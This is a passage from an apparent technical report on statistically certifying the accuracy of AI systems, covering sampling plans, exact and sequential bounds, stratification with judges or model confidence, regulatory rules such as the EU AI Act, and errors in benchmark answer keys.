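where the sum runs from k = 0 to c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims from n. The left side is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes. For a limit of 1%, the plans are:

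| Errors allowed | Checks | Chance of passing if true error rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect users equally well, but a developer with a good system would prefer the larger samples. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would need nearly 2,000 checks for an 80% chance of passing.

The number of checks needed depends mostly on how far the system's true accuracy is above the required level. Suppose a developer wants to certify at least 95% accuracy and the system is 97% accurate. Under the zero-error rule, which takes 59 checks, the system would pass only 17% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 630 checks, with up to 22 errors allowed. If the system were 96% accurate, the same chance would require about 2,700 checks. If it were 99% accurate, it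 would pass a plan with 124 checks and two errors allowed 87% of the time. The developer has to guess the true accuracy when choosing a plan, but a bad guess affects only the number of checks and the chance of passing.

Certifying several figures at once is harder than certifying one. Under the zero-error rule, certifying OpenAI's figure of under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in each of five domains would take 299 checks per domain, or 1,495 in all. Even if the true error rate were 0.1% in every domain, the system would pass all five audits only 22% of the time. Even a perfect system would fail a 299-check audit more than three times in four if checkers wrongly rejected 0.5% of true claims.

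### Exact bounds and clustered claims

As in the audits of knowledge graphs, the usual standard error is zero when a sample contains no errors, even though a system with an error rate of 5.8% would produce fifty error-free checks one time in twenty. Bounds calculated from this standard error are also misleading when there are only a few errors. With one error in 299 checks, the one-sided upper bound on the error rate is 0.9%, which would pass a limit of 1%. Auditors who used this method would pass a system with a true error rate of 1% about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

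Exact intervals, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoid this by directly using the probability of each possible error count. For x errors in n checks, the upper bound is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. One error in 299 checks gives a bound of 1.6%, so the system fails. The sample sizes in the tables above come from the same calculation.

These bounds apply to simple random samples. For a stratified sample, auditors can divide the 5% risk among the strata, compute an exact bound for each, and add the bounds using the usual weights. This method keeps the overall risk within 5% but gives a conservative bound. For the audit of 100,000 claims, it would lower the certifiable accuracy from 92.4% to just under 91%.

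Checking several claims from the same answer increases every sample size in the tables. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier example, 299 checks would become about 870. An audit that finds no errors cannot measure this effect, because it has no data on how errors correlate. The auditors would have to assume a value or take one from a pilot study. In the worst case, all the claims in an answer are true or false together, and the auditors would need 299 answers however many claims they checked in each. If they instead draw claims individually from the whole log, the exact bound holds no matter how the errors cluster.

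### Looking at the results early

Auditors who start with 299 checks and extend the sample when they find an error raise their chance of wrongly passing a system. Suppose they pass the system if there are no errors in 299 checks, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Each rule alone would pass a system exactly at the 1% limit no more than 5% of the time, but applying all three in turn would pass it 9.3% of the time because it gets three chances. If the auditors could keep extending the sample this way without limit, that system would be certain to pass eventually.

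One remedy is to plan a fixed number of looks and divide the risk among them. With three looks at 1.67% each, the first would need 408 checks without an error. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the auditors look. Cheng and colleagues cite methods for this by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) and Howard and colleagues (2021).

A simple sequential test, based on an idea from Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, keeps a running score. To certify an error rate below 1%, auditors might compare that limit with the 0.1% rate they hope for. The score starts at 1. Each true claim multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true error rate is 1% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditors can therefore check claims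 one at a time from a large log and pass the system as soon as the score reaches 20.

This plan takes 332 checks if there are no errors, compared with 299 under the fixed plan. It takes 587 with one error and 842 with two. In return for the extra checks, the auditors can stop at any time, and an early error no longer ends the audit. If the hoped-for rate is too optimistic, the guarantee still holds, but the system may never pass. For example, the score would tend to shrink for a system with a true error rate of 0.5%. To get the confidence sequence, the auditors repeat the calculation for every possible limit and keep the limits that the score has not ruled out.

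### The Pieces Technologies settlement

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". The attorney general's investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

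Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. According to HIPAA Journal, the company disputed the attorney general's press release, stood by its figure and paid no financial penalty. The settlement resolved the allegations without establishing the true error rate, and the press release contained no alternative estimate.

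The press release doesn't give a unit for the advertised rate. If the rate is per summary, certifying it under the zero-error rule would take 299,572 randomly chosen summaries without one severe hallucination. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take about 25,000 hours. Finding no severe hallucinations in 10,000 summaries would support only a claim of fewer than 30 per 100,000.

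Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. Even allowing for the finite log, ruling out 54 or more would require a sample of about 291,000 summaries. For most companies, a rate this low is too expensive to certify by random sampling alone. A claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000", which takes 2,995 error-free checks, would be more realistic.

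### What the law requires

The Texas case concerned what a company had advertised. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes American law on hallucinations as a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sector-specific rules, while European law makes accuracy central to compliance. The paper argues that accuracy is too narrow a goal, partly because a more accurate system can encourage people to trust it without checking. A certificate of "at least 95%" accuracy could have the same effect if readers took it as a promise about the particular answer they were reading.

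The EU's AI Act sets accuracy rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in recruitment and in some medical devices. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act's introductory text, in the Commission's *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

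Article 15 does not require a probability sample. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention sampling, confidence intervals or reference labels. A provider could declare a score on a fixed list of test questions without contradicting the article's wording, even if that score were a poor measure of accuracy in use.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the product laws in Annex I. It did so partly because technical standards were late.

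Those standards could still add sampling requirements. European standards bodies are preparing one on accuracy, EN 18229-4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector. The German standards institute, DIN, began its national project on the standard on 4 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists no draft. DIN still lists Part 2 of the same series as "Accuracy and robustness", although that part's abstract now describes transparency, so the two parts are easy to confuse. Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard, EN 18286, as published in 2026, and the 18229 series as still under development.

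In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their work by skipping the final formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard, so a statistician who objected to a draft's sampling rules might see them published unchanged. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these organisations write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

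In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it does not require a probability sample either. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy, recommends generalised linear mixed models. These models estimate how difficult each test question is and separate the sources of variation in the scores. They support model-based inference about benchmarks but do not provide a method for sampling the outputs that users received. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and describes its practices as preliminary. In August 2026, NIST also introduced TEVV-Athlon, a customisable framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

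### When a certificate lapses

An audit covers only past outputs, so people who rely on a certificate assume that the system still behaves the same way. The certificate should therefore list the model version, the audited population, the dates, the reference standard and an expiry date.

A new model version is the clearest reason for a certificate to lapse, because none of the sampled claims came from the new model. A change to the assistant's instructions or search engine is also a reason, even if the product keeps its name. Under the 2026 regulation, high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start can continue without a new assessment unless their design changes significantly, in which case the provider must meet all the requirements. An auditor needs a stricter rule, since a legally minor change could still alter the error rate.

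New users can make a certificate misleading even if the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of general claims wrong and 10% of medical ones. If medical claims make up 5% of the total, the overall error rate is 1.45%, and if they grow to 20%, it becomes 2.8%. Auditors who reported accuracy by topic could recalculate the total with the new shares. This assumes that the error rate within each topic has not changed, which may be wrong if the new users ask harder medical questions.

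A system can become less accurate as facts change, even if the model and its users stay the same. An assistant without web access will continue to name a minister who has resigned or recommend a dose that regulators have since reduced. How long a certificate should last therefore depends on the subject. Claims about current office-holders need more frequent checks than claims about ancient history.

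Small samples between full audits can detect large changes, but not quickly. Suppose auditors check 50 random claims a week from a system with a 1% error rate, and suspend the certificate if they find three or more errors. A false alarm would occur about once in 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to 3%, each weekly check would have only a 19% chance of catching it, so the certificate would stay in force for about five more weeks on average. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission must publish guidance on the providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

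## Simulated audits on fully labelled data

In a simulated audit, researchers can check whether the interval contains the true accuracy, which auditors never learn in a real audit. They take a data set with known labels, hide the labels, and draw a sample as an auditor would. They uncover only the sampled labels, compute the estimate and its interval, and compare both with the true value. They repeat this with new samples, often thousands of times.

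The repeated draws show any bias and give the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of an error in either direction. For an unbiased method, the RMSE equals the standard error. Halving the mean squared error (the square of the RMSE) is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of checks. Measuring coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, takes many draws. A method whose true coverage is 95% will usually show between 94.4% and 95.6% over 5,000 draws, but between 91% and 99% over 100.

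### Strata from a model's stated confidence

Auditors without a separate checker could form strata from the model's own confidence. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had models answer 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test and rate from 1 to 100 how likely each answer was to be correct. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% correctly. They divided its answers into five confidence bands, merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers, and repeated every audit 5,000 times.

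The table gives the results for 200 checks. The figure for simple random sampling comes from the usual formula, and the last column shows how many checks simple random sampling would need to give the same error.

| Design | RMSE | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 4.56 points | about 75 checks |
| Simple random sample | about 2.8 points | 200 checks |
| Proportional allocation | 2.46 points | about 250 checks |
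| Neyman allocation | 2.41 points | about 260 checks |

Equal allocation was much worse than using no strata. GPT-5.5's confidence was concentrated in a few bands, so equal allocation used most of the checks on small groups. For example, if 90% of the answers fell in one of five strata, equal allocation would use only 40 of 200 checks on that stratum, while proportional allocation would use 180.

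The Neyman figure is a best case because Choi and colleagues used the true variation within each stratum. Proportional allocation came within 0.05 points of that figure without using this information.

Stratifying by stated confidence worked even though confidence was a poor guide to the chance of being right. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 points for another model, but the bias in the estimates stayed near zero. On MMLU-Pro, stratifying saved only about a fifth of the checks.

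Choi and colleagues also tested a guarantee that holds whatever the pattern of errors, based on Hoeffding's inequality. With proportional allocation, the chance of missing the true accuracy by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

This formula requires 738 checks to keep the chance of a 5-point miss below 5%. The usual formula requires about 240 for a simple random sample from a model that is 80% accurate. In the simulations, misses were always rarer than the guarantee allowed. The study reports how often estimates missed by 5 points, but not the coverage of confidence intervals.

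### When calibrating a judge saves human labels

People's time could go into checking answers directly or into measuring an automated judge's error rates. To compare the two, Choi and colleagues define a label-efficiency ratio. It is the number of human labels that a simple random sample needs for a given precision, divided by the number needed to reach that precision with a judge and the Rogan-Gladen correction:

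η = θ(1 − θ)(s − a)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]²

As before, θ is the true accuracy, and s and a are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts. Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed if the ratio is above 1.

Eight models judged each other's answers, giving 56 target-judge pairs. The ratio of human labels needed without the judge to those needed with it was above 1 for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which means about 31% fewer human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating the judge would take four times as many labels as checking answers directly.

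These figures are best-case estimates of the savings from using judges. Choi and colleagues calculated them by putting error rates from the complete data into the formula, not by simulation. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of free judgements and the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration, found without any work. Once they added the price of running the judge, each of the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair.

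The ratio understates how useful the judges can be, because it tests only one way of using them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones, and was right 70.0% of the time. These rates imply that about 41% of the answers it judged were correct, which gives a ratio of about 0.25. The regression estimator, which also uses the accuracy people observe in their own sample, would need about 20% fewer labels with this judge than without it. The failure on MMMU-Pro therefore reflects a weakness in the Rogan-Gladen correction more than in the judges.

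### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Auditors can use a judge's scores before sampling, to form strata, and afterwards, to correct the estimate. Two studies began testing such combinations on AI models in 2024. Fogliato and colleagues, who worked on computer vision, examined stratification, sampling and estimation separately and showed that stratification can reduce how much a correction improves the estimate. Fisch and colleagues combined stratification with corrections from an automated judge of text.

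Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) made the same separation for language models in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three collections of human preferences between pairs of responses, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges. They also used AttributedQA, in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems. The simulated audits sampled a quarter of each collection.

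Dividing the items into ten strata by the judge's score, with proportional allocation, lowered the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on the preference data. It lowered the error by over 50% for more than half of the AttributedQA systems. Randomly shuffling the scores eliminated the gain, so the gain came from the information in the scores.

Correcting the estimate as well as stratifying by score added almost nothing. Even the best possible linear correction, which Liu and colleagues calculated from the complete labels, reduced the remaining error by only 1.0% to 5.3%. Without score strata, a correction fitted to the sampled labels reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference data, about as much as the strata had. Corrections add little to stratification because items in the same stratum already have similar scores. Fitting a separate correction in each of the ten strata made the error 3%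 to 9% larger than using none, because each fit relied on so few labels.

Changing the allocation had larger effects. Liu and colleagues gave more checks to the strata where the judge's probabilities suggested more variation. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the changes across all 19 ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave every answer in the top stratum a probability near 1 of being supported, so the rule cut that stratum's sample from 25 answers to five. But people had found about 23% of the stratum's answers unsupported. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before computing the allocation reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

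Auditors can try to avoid this by spending a fifth of their budget on a pilot sample and using the results to allocate the rest. The best version averaged the pilot-based allocation with the judge-based one. It had a lower error than the judge-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. One reason is that a stratum whose pilot happens to contain no errors gets few further checks, so the error-free pilot still dominates that stratum's average.

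Combining the pilot with the later checks in an unbiased way did not solve the problem. With the purely pilot-based allocation, coverage was still only 85% to 93%. The variance estimates were right on average because a few very large ones made up for many that were too small. The typical estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance, so most of the intervals were too narrow.

The more elaborate active methods also looked weaker when compared with a good simple design. The robust mixture that Li, Zrnic and Candès proposed had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but a lower error than ordinary proportional stratification for only four. It used more labels than planned in about 48% of runs.

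With 250 labels per system, proportional allocation identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of simulations, compared with 97.2% for judge-based allocation, although the judge-based method had estimated most systems' scores more accurately. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score strata, proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human labels. This is also the safest of these designs for a certificate, because auditors can fix every sample size in advance.

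### Estimating a score and guaranteeing its precision

When Cheng and colleagues sampled a second run for a quarter of the LiveCodeBench tasks, the estimates improved more than the guaranteed intervals did. The median reduction in mean squared error relative to uniform sampling was 87%, so the typical error shrank by nearly two-thirds, while the intervals narrowed by only about 30%.

The method needs many tasks, and repeated runs of a task must agree. One version was tested on constructed data in which all runs of a task gave the same result and about 10% of tasks had a second run. Its intervals were 31% wider than those from uniform sampling when there were 128 tasks, but 34% narrower when there were 512. On records of AI agents with up to two attempts per run, the main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. On records with up to 1,000 responses per run, it gave narrower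 intervals in 27 of 528 conditions, and the median interval was 51% wider. These results concern the cost of running a model repeatedly, not of human checks.

### A biased sample that grows

Choi, Liu and Cheng all simulated random sampling. Kawano and colleagues deliberately sampled non-randomly from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people scored 68,371 language model responses on a scale from 1 to 100 and chose which ones to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1.

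In the simulation, a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to enter the sample as a rejected one. The absolute correlation between being sampled and the rating was 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey. The bias remained as the sample grew, while confidence interval coverage fell far below 95%. For example, if 40% of the responses were chosen, the estimated average rating would settle about 3.7 points too low.

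Adding a judge would not have corrected the sample's bias. The judge, GPT-5-nano, scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the real gap was about 28. Its average error therefore differed between the two groups, so a sample with too many rejected responses would give the wrong average correction. In the 40% example, the difference estimator would still be about 3 points too low.

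### Estimates for small subgroups

A random sample that is large enough to estimate overall accuracy may contain only a few labels for each topic or language. Survey statisticians call this problem small area estimation. They usually address it by using data from other subgroups to improve the estimate for each one. Kawano and colleagues adapted this approach to AI evaluation and called it prediction-powered smoothing.

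The method first computes the regression estimate for each subgroup from its own labels and the judge's scores. It then predicts each subgroup's accuracy from a pattern fitted across all subgroups, such as the relationship between the judge's average score and human-checked accuracy. The final estimate is approximately

γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, with γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the squared standard error of the subgroup's own estimate, and σ² measures how far the true accuracies typically lie from the fitted pattern. Suppose a subgroup's own estimate is 60% with a standard error of 8 points, the prediction is 75%, and subgroups typically lie 5 points from the pattern. Then γ is 25/(25 + 64), or 0.28, and the final estimate is 70.8%. With more labels, d shrinks and the final estimate moves towards the subgroup's own estimate.

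Kawano and colleagues tested this on 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, divided into 34 types of task. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each type from about 27 labels. The table compares a weak predictor (the answers of an older maths model) with a strong one (the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly).

| Method | RMSE, weak predictor | RMSE, strong predictor |
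|---|---|---|
| Subgroup's own labels only | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Difference estimator | 10.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Regression estimator | 8.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Smoothing | 7.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Smoothing with related tasks grouped | 7.2 points | 5.9 points |

Coverage was between 93% and 95% for every method. Pulling the subgroup estimates towards a common average, without any predictor, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the predictors and from grouping tasks by benchmark.

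On PRISM, the subgroups were 63 combinations of language model and conversation type, with about 108 sampled ratings each. The best smoothed estimates had a typical error of 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 2.5 from the ratings alone. In one sample, the average interval for the least precisely measured quarter of subgroups narrowed from 15 points to 7. But one predictor was whether the user had chosen the response, which is closely related to the rating and has no equivalent in many products. With only the judge's scores as predictors, the best smoothed estimates had a typical error of 1.9 points.

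Smoothing is a risky basis for certifying a single subgroup. Its coverage averaged close to 95% across subgroups, but coverage for any one subgroup could be lower. If an assistant is much less accurate in one language than in the others, smoothing will pull that language's estimate towards the rest, and the error will be largest where labels are scarcest.

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, borrow information from other subgroups at an earlier step. They use those subgroups' labels to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ones, adjust the judge's scores, and then correct each subgroup's estimate with its own labels. A poor adjustment widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. They also prove that this helps in large samples only if the relationship is curved, since the regression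 estimator already allows for a straight-line one.

Their application had 72 subgroups, each comparing a model's answers to 186 election questions under two descriptions of the user, such as "I am a Democrat". In simulations, the adjusted scores gave the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. But with few labels per subgroup, coverage fell below 95% for every method that tuned the weight given to the judge, because these methods used the same labels to set the weight and to measure the remaining error. Fixing the weight at 1 improved coverage and hardly changed the adjusted method's error. People had labelled only 40 pairs of answers per subgroup, so the simulations used scores from GPT-5-mini as the true values. The results therefore show how well the method recovers one model's judgements from another's.

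### Choosing benchmark questions by prediction

Running a new model on a whole benchmark can be expensive, so some researchers run it on a small set of questions and predict the full score. *tinyBenchmarks*, a well-known 2024 paper by Maia Polo and colleagues, fits a statistical model to earlier systems' results, uses it to choose the questions, and estimates how the new system would do on the rest.

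Kawano and colleagues cite two studies that compared such methods with random selection. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found in 2025 that none of the methods they tested consistently beat the plain average over a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to fit the predictor. This is a serious limitation because developers usually want to test a model that is better than the old ones. The patterns in older models' mistakes may not hold for the better model, and there is no random sample to correct the prediction.

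Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2026) found that consistently ranking two models of similar accuracy correctly took subsets so large that random selection did about as well as specialised selection methods. A simple calculation shows why close comparisons need many questions. Suppose one model is right on 80% of a benchmark and another on 82%, and only one of the two is right on 14% of the questions. With 100 random questions, the better model would come out ahead only about two times in three. Raising that to 95% would take around 1,000 questions.

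Older models' results are safer when used to support random sampling, as in the phi-4 simulations, because the sampled labels can correct a bad predictor.

### Why reported savings differ so much

Some studies report savings far larger than any of these. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues cut a test of money-laundering detection from 1,015,669 bank transactions to 3,753, and another from 1,384,810 to 2,268. They kept every illicit transaction, about one in 800 in the first test, and sampled two legitimate ones for each, favouring those that other programs had flagged as suspicious. They then used inverse-probability weights to estimate performance on the full test.

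Estimating F1 from the subset needs the weights, because a model that labelled every transaction illicit would have an F1 score of 50% on the unweighted subset but only 0.25% on the first full test. With weights, the typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when the researchers sampled the same number of legitimate transactions uniformly.

| Study and method | Compared with | Reported gain |
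|---|---|---|
| Nitarach and colleagues, all rare cases plus a weighted sample | Testing every item | 271 and 611 times fewer items |
| Kawano and colleagues, best smoothing | Each subgroup's own labels | Mean squared error about 47% and 63% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, ten score strata, preference data | No score strata | Mean squared error 7% to 38% lower |
| Choi and colleagues, proportional confidence strata | Simple random sample | About 20% fewer checks |
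| Liu and colleagues, best linear correction | Ten score strata | Mean squared error 1% to 5% lower |

Much of the difference in savings comes from what each design is compared with. Any sample takes less work than a full test. The audits of GPT-5.5 used 200 checks instead of testing all 8,000 questions, a 40-fold reduction, but their strata saved only a fifth of the work of simple random sampling. The savings are smallest when the comparison design already uses the same scores.

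The largest savings also depended on information that an auditor of generated text would not have. Nitarach and colleagues could keep every illicit transaction because the labels already existed, and they saved on running models. Auditors cannot include every false claim in their sample, because the purpose of the audit is to find them. Even with this advantage, the average 95% intervals for F1 were 27 to 55 points wide. They contained the true value in all or nearly all simulations, so they were wider than necessary, and would be of little use for a certificate.

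Where labels are the main cost, savings depend on how well the available scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones and on how few labels each estimate has. Smoothing produced larger gains than the other methods because its initial samples were small and imprecise and its predictors were good. An auditor who wants one overall figure and has a mediocre judge should expect a gain closer to the 20% that Choi and colleagues found.

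### Answer keys and real reviewers

The simulations treat the stored labels as the truth. For MMLU-Pro, these labels come from a published answer key, and checking an answer means comparing one letter with another. Reviewers of free text need far longer, may disagree with each other and cannot settle every claim.

The results for AttributedQA's 19 systems are the most relevant here to checking factual claims, because people read each answer and its cited evidence. However, each answer had a single yes/no label, which the simulations assumed was correct. PRISM has free-form conversations, but its ratings measure users' satisfaction, and a user may be satisfied with a false answer.

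Reviewers' mistakes bias an estimate in the same way as a judge's, though Choi and colleagues did not simulate them. For a model with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 80.54%, reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of correct answers and wrongly accept 5% of incorrect ones would make the estimate 3.1 points too low. This bias is larger than the typical sampling error with 200 checks and proportional allocation.

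## Studies that re-check the reference labels

Suppose a model is 98% accurate and 3% of the reference labels are wrong, independently of whether the model is right. An auditor using these labels would mark 97% of the correct outputs and 3% of the incorrect ones as correct, so measured accuracy would be 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03, or 95.1%. The measured error rate would be 4.9%, more than double the true rate of 2%.

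A 3% rate of label errors is realistic. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, it had another person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, studied the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that label errors average at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets.

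The same label errors matter more as models improve:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Measured rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.9 |

If a developer halved a model's error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 4.9% to 3.9%. About three-quarters of the errors recorded after the improvement would be the checkers' mistakes.

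If the checkers share the model's mistakes, the bias goes the other way. This can happen when both rely on the same faulty web page. Suppose the checkers still misjudge 3% of the outputs, but accept every one of the model's errors (2% of outputs) and reject only 1% that are correct. Measured accuracy is then 99%, and the error rate looks half as large as it is. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for the bias:

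bias = a(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

Here θ is the true accuracy, and s and a are the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that people accept. If auditors know s and a, they can remove the bias with the Rogan-Gladen correction, treating people as the imperfect judge. As with an automated judge, the correction can be less precise than a direct estimate. For the 98% accurate model, measuring s to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,100 correct outputs with higher-standard labels. The same number of labels would directly estimate the model's accuracy to within about 0.8 points.

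### What map researchers found

Giles Foody, a geographer and an editor of the CEOS protocol, calculated how small errors in reference labels distort map assessments. In an example from 2010 that Tyukavina and colleagues repeat, a class covers 20% of a region, the map is 90% accurate and the reference labels are 95% accurate. The reference errors lower the class's measured producer's accuracy from 90% to 76.1%. This is because the reference labels wrongly put 4% of the region in the class, and the map, which correctly leaves out most of those pixels, is counted as having missed them. User's accuracy falls only from 69.2% to 67.3%, and the estimated area of the class rises from 20% to 23% of the region.

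Errors in reference labels distort estimates most for rare classes. In a deliberately extreme example from Foody (2013), reference labels that were 80% accurate made a class that covered 0.5% of the map appear to cover 20.3%. False claims are rare in the output of a good assistant, so audits of text face the same problem.

Expert labellers often disagree. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people interpreting images disagreed on about 30% of cases. In another study, from 2020, overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land.

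A map can also wrongly rank first in a comparison if mistakes in the reference labels are correlated with its own. Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%, then made reference sets in which half the mistakes were correlated with those of one map. That map ranked as the most accurate with every set, even when its accuracy was up to 13 percentage points lower than another's. Evaluators who use one developer's model to help write an answer key risk favouring that developer in the same way.

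The CEOS protocol describes several remedies. If several people label every unit, auditors can take the majority label. With three independent checkers who are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 5% of the time. Many map assessments instead use consensus labels, where people label units separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on.

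Auditors can also include the variation between labellers in the standard error. They can have several people label the same random subsample, or divide the sample at random into parts and give each part to a different person. The second method requires no repeat labelling, because differences between the parts show how much the result depends on who labelled them. Neither method detects mistakes that every labeller makes.

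Making reference labels more accurate usually helps more than adding labels. In Radoux and Bogaert's comparison, 100 sites with 99% accurate labels gave a smaller typical error in estimated overall accuracy than 10,000 sites with 95% accurate labels.

### Re-checking AI test sets

In an early study of this kind, MMLU-Redux (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts re-check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Because they did not choose questions by how models had answered, these figures estimate how common errors are in the test itself.

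In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version of OpenAI's 4,326-question SimpleQA. They removed duplicates, balanced topics and resolved conflicts between sources. Because they discarded questions for many reasons besides wrong answers, the size of the cut is not an estimate of the share of wrong answers in the original.

Estimates of the label error rate in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, vary widely. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which tends to let in wrong answer keys because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors, explains that the original reviewers were not expected to verify every solution in full. Before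 release, the organisers had students at leading American universities solve 200 questions, corrected the kinds of fault they found, and repeated this with 200 new questions. They estimated a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. Even if the 200 questions were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

The research organisation FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question on which a single expert dissented. Much of the dispute was therefore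 about how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so the 46% of questions revised is not the share with wrong answers. Scores on the whole text-only test rose by about a quarter as much as scores on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, which suggests that those questions made up roughly 26% of the test.

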